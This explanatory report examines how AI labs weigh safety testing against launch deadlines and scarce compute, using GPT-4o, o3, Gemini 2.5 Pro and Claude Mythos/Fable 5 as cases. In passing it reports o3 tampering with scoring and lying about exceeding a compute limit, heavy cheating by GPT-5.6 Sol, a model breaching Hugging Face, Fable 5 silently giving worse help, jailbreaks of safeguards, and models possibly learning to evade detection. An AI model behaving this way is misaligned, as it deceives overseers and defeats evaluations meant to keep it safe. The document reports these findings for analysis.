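# Deadline pressure and scarce opportunities in AI release decisions

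## How release decisions are made and when the next chance is scarce

A release decision is a developer's choice to make an AI model available, including to whom, when, and with which safeguards. The companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, make these decisions without knowing everything a model can do. A model that finds software flaws for a security team can also find them for an attacker. More testing and stronger safeguards lower the risk, but they take time. Delay hurts the company when a rival is about to launch, when a block of computers is free for only a month, or when the company has already given its customers a date.

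Spacecraft engineers and drug regulators faced this problem before AI developers did. They have to decide whether to delay to reduce a risk when the next opportunity may be slow to come. Two terms help compare such cases. A window is a limited period in which a training run or a release is possible or unusually valuable. The waiting interval is the time between the present opportunity and the next comparable one, which may be a day or several years.

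### From pretraining to release

Work on a large language model begins with pretraining, a long stage in which the model learns from a very large body of data, mostly by predicting how a text continues. The developer then uses reinforcement learning (RL), giving the model tasks and rewarding it for successful behaviour, such as writing code that runs. Both stages occupy large clusters of specialised chips. Testers look for dangerous abilities, engineers add safeguards by training the model to refuse certain requests, installing filters and monitoring accounts, and someone decides whether to release the model. These stages overlap because developers also test models during training.

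OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes in detail who makes release decisions. It covers models that might contribute to severe harm, which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs these safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

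Before a release, staff run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, so that the scores approach what a determined attacker could get out of it. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The panel either decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for a "deep dive", such as probing by human experts. For a model over a threshold, staff also write a report on the ways harm could occur, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the remaining risk. The panel then recommends release, asks for more tests of the safeguards, or proposes tighter conditions.

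The panel's recommendation is not binding. The chief executive or a delegate decides whether to release and accepts the remaining risk. Company leaders also appoint the panel's members and can decide without the panel. The board can reverse a decision, and OpenAI (2025) said in a February update on its voluntary commitments that the board's safety committee has the authority to delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns. The person who accepts the risk therefore also answers for revenue and launch dates, and is checked only if the board steps in.

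These rules are changing. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A Japanese news account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, that employees use it in their daily work before the public does, that outside parties test the most capable models, and that the company may stop training or drop a release if the evidence falls short. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had also argued in September that developers should have to produce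 structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run. A developer thus faces several decisions of this kind before launch day, and it can lose its chance to do a training run as well as its chance to release a model.

### What can run short

Specialised chips are the obvious scarce resource. Companies divide them among training runs and the service that customers pay for, so a team that gives up its slot may have to wait until another project finishes. Safety work needs the same chips. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, which leaves less capacity for everything else. Even when a model has been tested and is safe enough to release, the company may lack the hardware to run it for everyone who wants it.

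There are few skilled testers. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators in November 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*: Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire and METR. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, took on two assessments centred on OpenAI's largest RL run. Its researchers had also recently reviewed internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic, WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported. When rivals rely on the same specialists, one company's schedule may determine how many weeks of testing another gets.

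A lead is how far, in months or capability, one developer is ahead of its nearest rival. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). A six-week delay uses up about half of a three-month lead. OpenAI complained that its own pause in training had weakened its competitive position, and that it did not know whether other laboratories held themselves to comparable standards (InfoCom, *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, 2026). Both companies are describing their own sacrifices, so their statements are better evidence of how executives think about a lead than of how much a month of it is worth.

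Public attention can be scarce too. If a company holds its developer conference once a year and a model isn't ready for the keynote, the company has to wait until the following year to present it to that audience, even if the model is ready a week later.

### Hard and soft dates

A hard date is one set by physics, a contract or the law. A launch window to Mars opens about every 26 months, and no manager can bring the next one forward. The end of a lease on computing capacity on 30 June is also a hard date, though paying more or hiring a lawyer may sometimes get it extended.

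A soft date is one the developer has set for itself or guessed from rivals' plans. WPXI reported that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January, and that Amodei said he would extend the delay if safety progress did not satisfy the company by then. Missing a soft date can still hurt the developer because customers plan around announcements, and a promise to investors or a signed contract can make a soft date nearly as firm as a hard one. A date guessed from a rival's plans is also less reliable, because the rival may not launch at all.

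Outsiders can rarely check a soft date. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary on Anthropic's delay, fairly points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original November date. Outsiders have the same difficulty checking a company's claim that a deadline left it no choice. Whether that claim holds depends largely on who set the date and what would have happened if the company had missed it.

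### Weighing now against later

Suppose a release has benefit B and probability p of causing harm H. Releasing now is worth B − pH. Waiting is worth d(B − qH), where q is the lower probability of harm after more work and d is the share of the value that remains after the wait. Scarcity can change the decision by lowering d. If the delay is a few weeks and no rival is near, d may stay close to 1, but it may fall far below 1 if the next chance to release is a year away.

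With the hypothetical values B = 100, H = 2,000, p = 3% and q = 1%, releasing now is worth 100 − 60 = 40. A release after the extra work would be worth 100 − 20 = 80, so waiting is worth 76 if d = 0.95 and 32 if d = 0.4. Waiting is better if d is above 0.5 and releasing now is better if d is below 0.5, so the loss from waiting can change the decision even when the model and the evidence about it stay the same.

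Solving for p instead gives the highest risk the developer will tolerate. With d = 0.95, releasing now beats waiting only if p is below 1.2%. With d = 0.4, the limit is 3.4%, nearly three times as high.

The decision also depends heavily on who bears the harm. Suppose the developer collects the whole benefit but bears only a fifth of the harm, so that H is 400 for the developer. Releasing now is then worth 88 to the developer and waiting is worth 96d, so the two are equal when d is about 0.92. A delay that reduces the value by a tenth is enough to make this developer release now, although for everyone together waiting would be worth 72 and releasing now only 40.

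Scarcity can justify only a limited risk. In the example, B − pH is negative once p exceeds 5%, so it is better not to release now even if the window never opens again. For the developer that bears a fifth of the harm, the limit is 25%.

The calculation is crude. People have to guess p, q and d, and those people often include some who want to launch. It also treats d as fixed, though rivals may speed up or slow down in response to a delay. And it undervalues waiting when further tests could lead the developer to cancel. Suppose the 3% stands for a one-in-ten chance of a hidden flaw that leads to harm 30% of the time. If a test were certain to find the flaw, the developer could cancel if the flaw exists and release safely if it doesn't. Waiting would then be worth 90d instead of 80d, and the break-even value of d would fall to about 0.44.

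### Deciding by a safety bar

A safety bar is a standard that a model must meet before release, whatever the benefit of releasing it. If the bar is a 2% chance of harm, the model in the example fails today at 3% and would pass later at 1%. The developer therefore waits whether d is 0.95 or 0.4, because the bar does not depend on the length of the wait.

Most companies' written policies include something of this kind. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve policies and found conditions for halting deployment in nine and for halting development in eight. The British government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* likewise describes companies setting risk thresholds in advance and being ready to pause if the promised safeguards are missing. OpenAI applied this reasoning in August 2026, when it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical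 capabilities* that it had slowed down because its standards had to stay ahead of the risks. Deliberately slowing capability work so that safety work can keep up is usually called pacing.

A bar is attractive because a company can set it before anyone has a launch to defend. Its drawback is that it ignores the value lost through delay. If d is 0.4, applying the bar loses 8 units of value in the example, and users may bear part of that loss. Real bars are also less precise than 2%. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the company judges what is sufficient. Wording that vague can leave a company considerable room to weigh risk against the losses from delay, even when its rule is called a bar.

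### Three effects of a deadline

A developer that openly weighs the risks of a release against the wait for the next opportunity may accept more risk when that wait is long. Deadlines also affect decisions in ways that are harder to defend.

The developer may gather less evidence, for example by giving outside testers five days with a model instead of five weeks. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) built a mathematical model of how gaps in testing affect estimates of danger. They place dangers on a single scale, y, and assign each level a sensitivity r(y), the rate at which tests detect it. The estimate is the highest level that any test detects, so any error is an underestimate. If a system's true level is y₁ and the threshold is y*, the chance of noticing that the system has crossed the threshold is 1 − exp(−R), where R is the total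 of r(y) between y* and y₁. With R = 2, testers catch 86% of crossings. If a rushed schedule halves the sensitivity, they catch 63%, and the share they miss rises from 14% to 37%. These values of R are invented for illustration. In the paper's own simulations, Bova and colleagues trace both underestimated danger and late detection partly to competition between laboratories.

The developer may lower the standard. For example, a company that used to accept at most a 1% chance of harm accepts 3% because a rival launches on Thursday. OpenAI has a written provision for something similar, triggered by a rival's conduct rather than a date. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, then acknowledge the change publicly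 and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the provision divided safety experts when it appeared. The conditions make it much narrower than permission to match whatever a rival does, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

A developer may also read the same evidence more favourably as a launch approaches. If a model misbehaves in two out of a hundred test runs, managers who would have ordered an investigation months earlier might blame a faulty test in launch week. Formal procedures leave room for this. OpenAI, for example, bases its threshold findings on "holistic judgment" as well as on scores. Some discretion is necessary because tests do go wrong. But a generous reading is the hardest of these changes for outsiders to prove, because the developer still ran the tests and kept its written standard, and changed only its conclusion.

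### Releasing to a few users first

A developer can release a model to a small or restricted group now and widen access later, a practice known as staged deployment. Anthropic began with restricted access for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. OpenAI counts such limits among its safeguards because it reasons that people whose identity and purpose it has checked are unlikely to use the model for severe harm.

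The earlier example can include this option. Suppose vetted users yield 30 of the 100 units of benefit immediately, with a 0.2% chance of the same harm, an expected loss of 4 units. The wide release yields the remaining 70 units after the extra work has cut the chance of harm to 1%, an expected loss of 20. The total is 26 + 50d.

| Choice | d = 0.95 | d = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone now | 40 | 40 |
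| Wait, then release to everyone | 76 | 32 |
| Restricted release now, wide release later | 73.5 | 46 |

On these figures, restricted release is the best choice for any d between about 0.28 and 0.87. It gives up little value when little is lost by waiting, and keeps a good part of the value when much is lost. But this result depends on the 0.2% chance of harm in the restricted phase, which could be as high as 1% if a vetted user leaks access or if the model can do damage without a malicious user. At 1%, the total for restricted release at d = 0.4 falls to 30, below both of the simpler choices.

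## Launch dates and shrinking test time, 2022 to 2025

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022, several months before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. It could have released a chatbot to the public first, but it kept Claude for safety research. The company explained in its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety* that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities and was wary even of demonstrating what its best models could do. It began offering Claude to customers in 2023, after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

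Anthropic gave up the chance to be first, and ChatGPT won the first mass audience. No comparable opportunity would follow, because a company can introduce the public to a new kind of product only once. Any estimate of how much money Anthropic lost is a guess, since nobody knows how people would have responded to a chatbot from a company few had heard of. Anthropic also wrote its explanation for the decision afterwards, and that explanation flatters the company.

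None of the three effects of a deadline appears here, because Anthropic let the opportunity pass. Unusually, it counted rivals' reactions among the harms of a release. In later cases, rivals' plans have mostly been a reason to hurry.

### Six months for GPT-4

Testers had six months with GPT-4 before OpenAI launched it in March 2023, according to people Cristina Criddle interviewed for the Financial Times two years later. One tester told her that some of the model's dangerous abilities emerged only two months into testing. *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (Goldbach, 2025) reproduces most of her article.

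That remark is the best evidence from these years that the length of testing matters, but it comes from one anonymous person, and it is unclear what the abilities were or why they took so long to appear. Perhaps the testers needed two months to learn how to get the most out of an unfamiliar model, so a one-week test would have missed the danger. Or they may have reached that subject only in the third month, and with a better plan they would have found the same thing in days.

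GPT-4 shows no effects of a deadline either. It matters because people who later complained of haste at OpenAI used it as their point of comparison.

### One week for GPT-4o

In the spring of 2024, OpenAI's leaders set a May launch date for GPT-4o, a model meant to power ChatGPT. The launch was the first major test of the company's Preparedness Framework, then a few months old. The Washington Post reported on the launch that July. The Sun Journal, a newspaper in Maine, carried the full article, and the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* (2024) summarized it on 12 July.

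Three people familiar with the matter told the Post that members of the safety team had felt pressed to hurry through testing, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had sent out invitations to a launch party before the testing began. The testers fitted the evaluations for catastrophic risk into a single week, despite complaints from employees.

A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, gave the Post a different account. He had seen in April that time would be tight, and had agreed a fallback with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and other leaders. If the tests found anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed for weeks so it could start as soon as the model was ready, and it had human evaluators waiting in several cities, at a cost of hundreds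 of thousands of dollars. He thought a week was enough to complete the tests, but he conceded that the timing had been "squeezed" and that afterwards the team had said, "Let's not do it again."

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and acknowledged that the launch was stressful. She also said that OpenAI had held back some multimedia features to continue the safety work and would allow more time in future. Holding back those features was a small case of staged deployment.

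This decision was better than the party invitations suggest because OpenAI's team had an older version ready. A team that can only approve a launch or stop it faces great pressure to approve. After a bad result, OpenAI could have kept the date and launched the older version, with some loss of quality. In the earlier calculation, this fallback reduces what the company would lose by withholding the new version.

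The deadline reduced both the evidence and the time to consider it. The team warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results. Nothing in the Post's account indicates that OpenAI lowered the standard. It is harder to judge whether anyone interpreted the results too favourably. Staff expected the model to pass, and OpenAI had a motive to see it pass because it had already planned the launch party, but none of the people quoted describes an alarming result that someone explained away.

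OpenAI's leaders had chosen the launch date and could have delayed it by a few weeks, though the company would have lost some publicity and competitive position. Any catastrophic misuse would have mostly harmed people outside the company.

### Days for o3

Criddle's April 2025 article was about o3, a model designed for complex reasoning. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told her that it had become less thorough, with too little time and staff to find and reduce risks. Some testers had less than a week. Her sources blamed competition with Meta, Google and xAI. On 11 April, Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summed up the change as a drop in testing time from months to days. OpenAI launched o3 five days later.

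OpenAI replied that the schedule was shorter because it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

The time available varied among testers. OpenAI stated in its system card for o3, the safety report released at launch, that METR's work spanned 15 days. METR worked on earlier checkpoints, versions of the model saved partway through development. A span of 15 days is compatible with Criddle's "some testers" but still far below six months.

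The complaints about o3 also covered what the testers examined. OpenAI had promised to train special versions of its models for misuse, for instance on virology data, and to measure how much more dangerous they became. Criddle found that it had done this only in a limited way and with an older, weaker model. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that the safety report for o3-mini, an earlier model, contains such a result only for GPT-4o. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, argued that companies that skip these tests may be underestimating the worst risks of their models. OpenAI answered that the field has no agreed method for such tests.

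A former member of OpenAI's technical staff objected to testing checkpoints, because the public then gets a model that nobody has tested in its final form. OpenAI called the checkpoints "basically identical" to the released models. It also gave outside assessors the final launch candidates for o3, which answers part of the objection.

All of this suggests that release decisions rested on less evidence. There is a weaker case that the standard for release also changed. o3 was the first model to launch under a new version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported on launch day that the new version no longer counts mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI's advisory group therefore judged o3 on its biological and chemical, cyber, and self-improvement abilities, and found it below the "High" threshold on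 each. A company is unlikely to rewrite its whole framework to release one model, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the launch date caused the change.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and called it its most capable model yet. It did not publish a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety results. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, contrast this with Google's earlier promises. At the White House in July 2023, the company had agreed to publish such reports for all major new models, and it had made similar commitments under a G7 code that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

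A Google spokesperson said on 2 April that the company had run both "development" and "assurance" evaluations on the model before release, and that a report was "forthcoming". The report had still not appeared a week later. Google did not answer when Nolan and Kahn asked whether British or American government testers had examined the model, although Britain's institute had received earlier Gemini models.

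Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group in Washington, argued that if companies cannot keep even their most basic voluntary promises when they release a model, they are releasing models too quickly. That is a fair inference about priorities, since a company that wanted the model card out on time could have delayed the launch until it was written. It is weaker evidence about testing, because Google said that the tests took place and only the publication was late.

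So the case does not establish that Google gathered less evidence or read it more favourably. If publication counts as a condition of release, Google did lower a standard, but that standard concerned disclosure, not how much danger Google would accept. The delay in publishing mainly hurt outsiders, who had to decide whether to trust the model before they could see the results. They had the same problem with other companies. OpenAI, for example, published the safety report for its Deep Research tool weeks after releasing it.

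### A model of testing under competition

Bova and colleagues, whose formula for the chance of detecting a dangerous ability appeared in the previous section, also described in October 2024 how competition could reduce testing over several generations of models. They argue that an early release can win a market because users attract more users. A developer that can guess when its rival will launch therefore has a soft deadline, since testing past that date puts this advantage at risk. In this scenario, the developer keeps testing short and predictable, and it spends less and less on new tests as models become more capable and the rewards of release grow.

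The damage is not visible at first. Tests take time to build, and early spending funds tests for dangers that no model yet poses. Estimates of danger remain good, and may even improve, as long as new models stay within the range of those tests. Eventually the models exceed that range. In the simulation this happens around the danger threshold, so the estimates become inaccurate just when a decision depends on them. By then, anyone who had watched the estimates improve would have been reassured.

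A simpler example in the paper shows roughly how large the effect is. Danger runs from 0 to 10, and the threshold is 5. Suppose tests detect danger at a rate of 0.5 per unit along the whole scale, which matches the published results, and a model's true level is 10. The total sensitivity between the threshold and the true level, R, is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, so the chance of missing the crossing altogether is exp(−2.5), or about 8%.

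Now suppose the evaluators lacked the resources to build good tests above level 6, so the rate there is only 0.1. R falls to 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.9, and the chance of a miss rises to 41%. Evaluators who had tested four times as intensively up to level 6 would miss only 9%, because their heavy testing between the threshold and level 6 compensates for the weak testing above it. If the threshold is well above level 6, even they would miss more than 80% of crossings. Testing below the threshold adds nothing to R, so a developer can run many familiar tests and still have little chance of noticing a new danger.

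The model supports weaker conclusions about competition than its framing might suggest. The text mentions a soft deadline, but no variable in the equations represents a rival's schedule. Bova and colleagues also compute the consequences of a fall in investment that they assume rather than derive from competing firms' choices. Money is a poor proxy for time, since OpenAI spent heavily on a very short test of GPT-4o. Bova and colleagues concede that the tests' sensitivity is hard to estimate from any real evaluation.

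They name another danger of deadlines but leave it out of the mathematics. Under a tight deadline, people may dismiss an early warning as a false alarm and then spend their remaining effort justifying the dismissal. New tests designed to justify it can distort the estimate further. The GPT-4o and o3 reports neither show nor rule out this kind of favourable reading of evidence.

### Whether a shorter test is a worse one

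OpenAI's defence of its schedule is partly right, because two weeks of testing can reveal a good deal. If a model misbehaves in one attempt out of a hundred, a tester needs about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and an automated system can run those in parallel in a day. METR had 15 days with o3 and the smaller o4-mini, and found that o3 tried to cheat its way to a high score in roughly 1% of task attempts. On one task, which asked it to make a program run faster, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by changing the timer. Apollo Research caught o3 breaking a limit on computing credits and then lying about it.

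Automation helps less with dangers that have no test yet. Someone has to think of the danger, collect the specialised data and learn how to get the model to do its best. To do six months of testing in one week, a team would have to work 26 times as fast. That is plausible for rerunning a fixed set of questions but much less so for building a virology test from scratch. Work done before the model arrives narrows the difference, as OpenAI's rehearsals for GPT-4o did, provided the new model's dangers resemble those the team prepared for.

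These accounts do not establish whether the missing test time harmed anyone. Criddle wrote before o3 had launched, so her sources could only warn of possible harm. The people who spoke to the Post complained about the process and expected GPT-4o to pass. Attributing harm to a short test would require showing that a longer test would have revealed the flaw and that the company would have acted on it.

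The parents of a 16-year-old tried to make that connection in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit they filed in California in August 2025. Their son had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. They alleged in the complaint that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o out ahead of a Google announcement and squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. OpenAI has denied responsibility for the death. The week of testing that the Post described covered catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, so several more weeks of the same tests might have taught OpenAI nothing about how the model responds to a suicidal teenager.

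### Testing periods in 2026

Outside testers now usually have between one and four weeks to test a model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, an online compilation by miclchen, gathers testing periods from developers' and testers' documents. METR's figures for its own work include one week with GPT-4.5 before its release and, later that year, four weeks with GPT-5.

| Model and launch | Time reported | Who tested | Source |
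|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | six months | testers generally | Goldbach |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | one week | OpenAI's own team | Sun Journal |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | about one week | METR | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | one week | METR | METR |
| o3, April 2025 | 15 days; under a week for some others | METR and others | OpenAI; Goldbach |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | four weeks | METR | METR |
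| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | seven days | UK AI Security Institute | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | two weeks | METR | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | eight days | SecureBio | miclchen |

The figures are not strictly comparable. Some count the days between a tester's first access and the launch, while others count the days that one group spent working. A developer's own tests may last much longer. Even so, the figures show one large drop between GPT-4 and the models of 2024, rather than a steady decline. Since then, the periods have moved up and down but stayed well below six months.

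A short schedule can leave the fix for a known problem unchecked, as may have happened with GPT-5.5. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the model's safeguards on many kinds of forbidden request, in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said that it had fixed the flaw and that its own outside testers had confirmed the repair. But the institute was not able to verify the final version of the safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Whether or not lack of time was the reason, OpenAI released the model with less independent evidence than it could have had.

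By June there were signs of more generous schedules. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that the company had spent "multiple weeks" attacking and strengthening its next model's safeguards. Later in the year, OpenAI was willing to delay or drop launches of its Astra models.

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that testers now lack more than time. OpenAI gave METR a version without the usual safeguards and let it read the model's unedited reasoning, but METR (2026) still could not produce a trustworthy estimate of the model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Another month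 with the same tasks would not have settled how to count the cheating. METR relied instead on other test scores from OpenAI and the general trend in AI progress to judge that Sol fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement.

METR also warned that a future model might appear well behaved because it had learned to avoid detection, and that testers could not rule this out in an ordinary pre-release evaluation but would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. METR has begun to work this way. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two broader risk assessments, one from February to March 2026 and another from August to October, and proposes that developers work with METR to produce evidence about their internal AI development. Such work need not end by a model's release date.

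## Claude Mythos Preview, restricted access and limited computing capacity

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, early signs in training had worried the company enough that, for the first time, it spent 24 hours reviewing whether a model might damage its internal systems before letting staff use it.

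The model was extremely good at breaking into software. In a few weeks it found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's developers), nearly all without human guidance. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in a video program, and automated tools had tested that line five million times. *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 7 April that Anthropic would not release the model to the public. Eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software would use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use.

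Anthropic said in the system card that its decision to restrict access did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that contains its safety bars. Under that policy, it had judged catastrophic risks to be low, and it expected the risk from new biological and chemical weapons to stay low even after a general release. Its own rules would therefore have let it sell the model. Holding the model back speaks well of Anthropic's caution, but it also meant that no published standard governed when the public could have it. Anthropic said only that it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs.

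In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, perhaps without safeguards, so defenders had to fix as much as they could before then. They were finding flaws much faster than they could fix them. Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the company and its partners had found over 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. In its separate scan of open-source software, Anthropic had told the code's maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, of which they had patched 75. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

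### Nine weeks to a public version

Anthropic planned to try its new safeguards on a less capable Opus model before using them on models like Mythos. On 22 May it wrote that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough for a public release. It repeated this on 2 June in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which offered access to about 150 more organisations. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone.

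Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explained that Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to its vetted partners on the day it released Fable 5. The two differ in their safeguards. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable 5 and stop those about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (training another model on Fable's answers). The older Claude Opus 4.8 can answer them instead. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, adds that Fable 5 at first also gave deliberately worse help with building advanced AI, without telling the user. After an outcry, Anthropic made that limit visible too.

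A week is a short time to develop adequate safeguards. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before launch, so its public statements may have lagged behind the work.

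The June announcement also suggests another explanation. Anthropic had written that it wanted safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough not to get in the way of legitimate security work. But it set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, with a wider margin than in any earlier launch. Anthropic may have temporarily given up on precision while still holding to its standard for stopping attackers. That would be a sensible way to release sooner, since the main drawback is that some users get weaker answers to harmless questions.

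A less charitable reading is that Anthropic relaxed its standard for what counts as dangerous because it wanted to launch. The evidence is circumstantial. Nolan points out that the company had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing just over a week earlier, and Penn said that it had wanted to make the model available safely "as soon as we could". No known contract or law required a launch on 9 June. If Anthropic did overestimate its safeguards, the people at risk were mainly users of unpatched software, who had no say in the decision.

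### Nineteen days offline

Fable 5 was on sale for three days. On 12 June the US government placed both new models under export controls, which barred any foreign national from using them, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. In a statement that evening, which the software developer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

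A report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners, led to the controls. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was a minor lapse, because much weaker models, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration when the company repeated the test. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers regained access the next day.

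Most of this account comes from Anthropic, including the claim that government testers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If they did, the order looks like a heavy response to a narrow fault. Relations were already bad, since the Pentagon had earlier labelled Anthropic a risk to its supply chain and the two were in court. Even so, it is clear enough that customers lost access over a doubt about the safeguards and regained it after a repair. Nothing suggests that computing capacity played a part.

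### The argument over capacity

Capacity had been in dispute since April. Within days of the Mythos announcement, OpenAI sent some of its investors a note about its advantage in computing power. Ghaffary's *OpenAI tells investors it has computing advantage over Anthropic* describes the note from a copy that Bloomberg had seen. OpenAI put its own capacity in 2025 at 1.9 gigawatts, measured by the electricity its computers can draw, and estimated Anthropic's at 1.4. It also cited the analyst Ben Thompson, who had suggested that computing constraints might have affected the decision to restrict Mythos. Thompson was guessing from outside Anthropic, and OpenAI's note was meant to persuade investors that its own enormous spending on data centres was wise.

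Limited computing capacity was a plausible reason for restricting access to Mythos. Anthropic had struggled at times that spring to keep its services online, and unnamed people told reporters that wider access would wait until the company could serve the model reliably. At the end of April the White House opposed a plan to admit about 70 more organisations. Lowenkron and Anderson's *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials feared Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve them without slowing the government's own use. David Sacks, a presidential adviser on AI, was among those who believed Anthropic had less capacity than its rivals, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*.

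In a statement carried by Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson denied that computing capacity was limiting access to Mythos, saying "Compute is not a constraint." Amodei said that Mythos used a very small share of the company's capacity. That may well be true, but a model with some 50 customers uses little capacity because no one else has access, and its current share doesn't show how much capacity millions of users would need.

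Anthropic itself acknowledged a shortage in June. Customers who paid per use could have Fable 5 from the first day. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reported that subscribers on a flat monthly fee had it only until 22 June, after which they would have to buy credits, and that Anthropic planned to restore it to their plans when it had enough capacity. The two statements are compatible, because Anthropic could have had enough chips for 70 more organisations but too few for all its subscribers.

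### Checking the dates

If limited computing capacity had determined who could use Claude Mythos Preview, access should have widened as new computers arrived. A restriction based on safeguards should have kept the model from the public until the classifiers were ready.

| Date in 2026 | Change in access | Safeguards | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | about 50 organisations | Anthropic says it needs better ones | rivals and analysts suspect a shortage |
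| 2 June | about 150 more organisations | still not ready for the public | no stated change |
| 9 June | Fable 5 for everyone | new classifiers | flat-fee plans included only until 22 June |
| 12 June | nobody | reported bypass | no stated role |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | another classifier | flat-fee plans limited again |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 for everyone; Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners | the public version keeps its safeguards | more computers on order |

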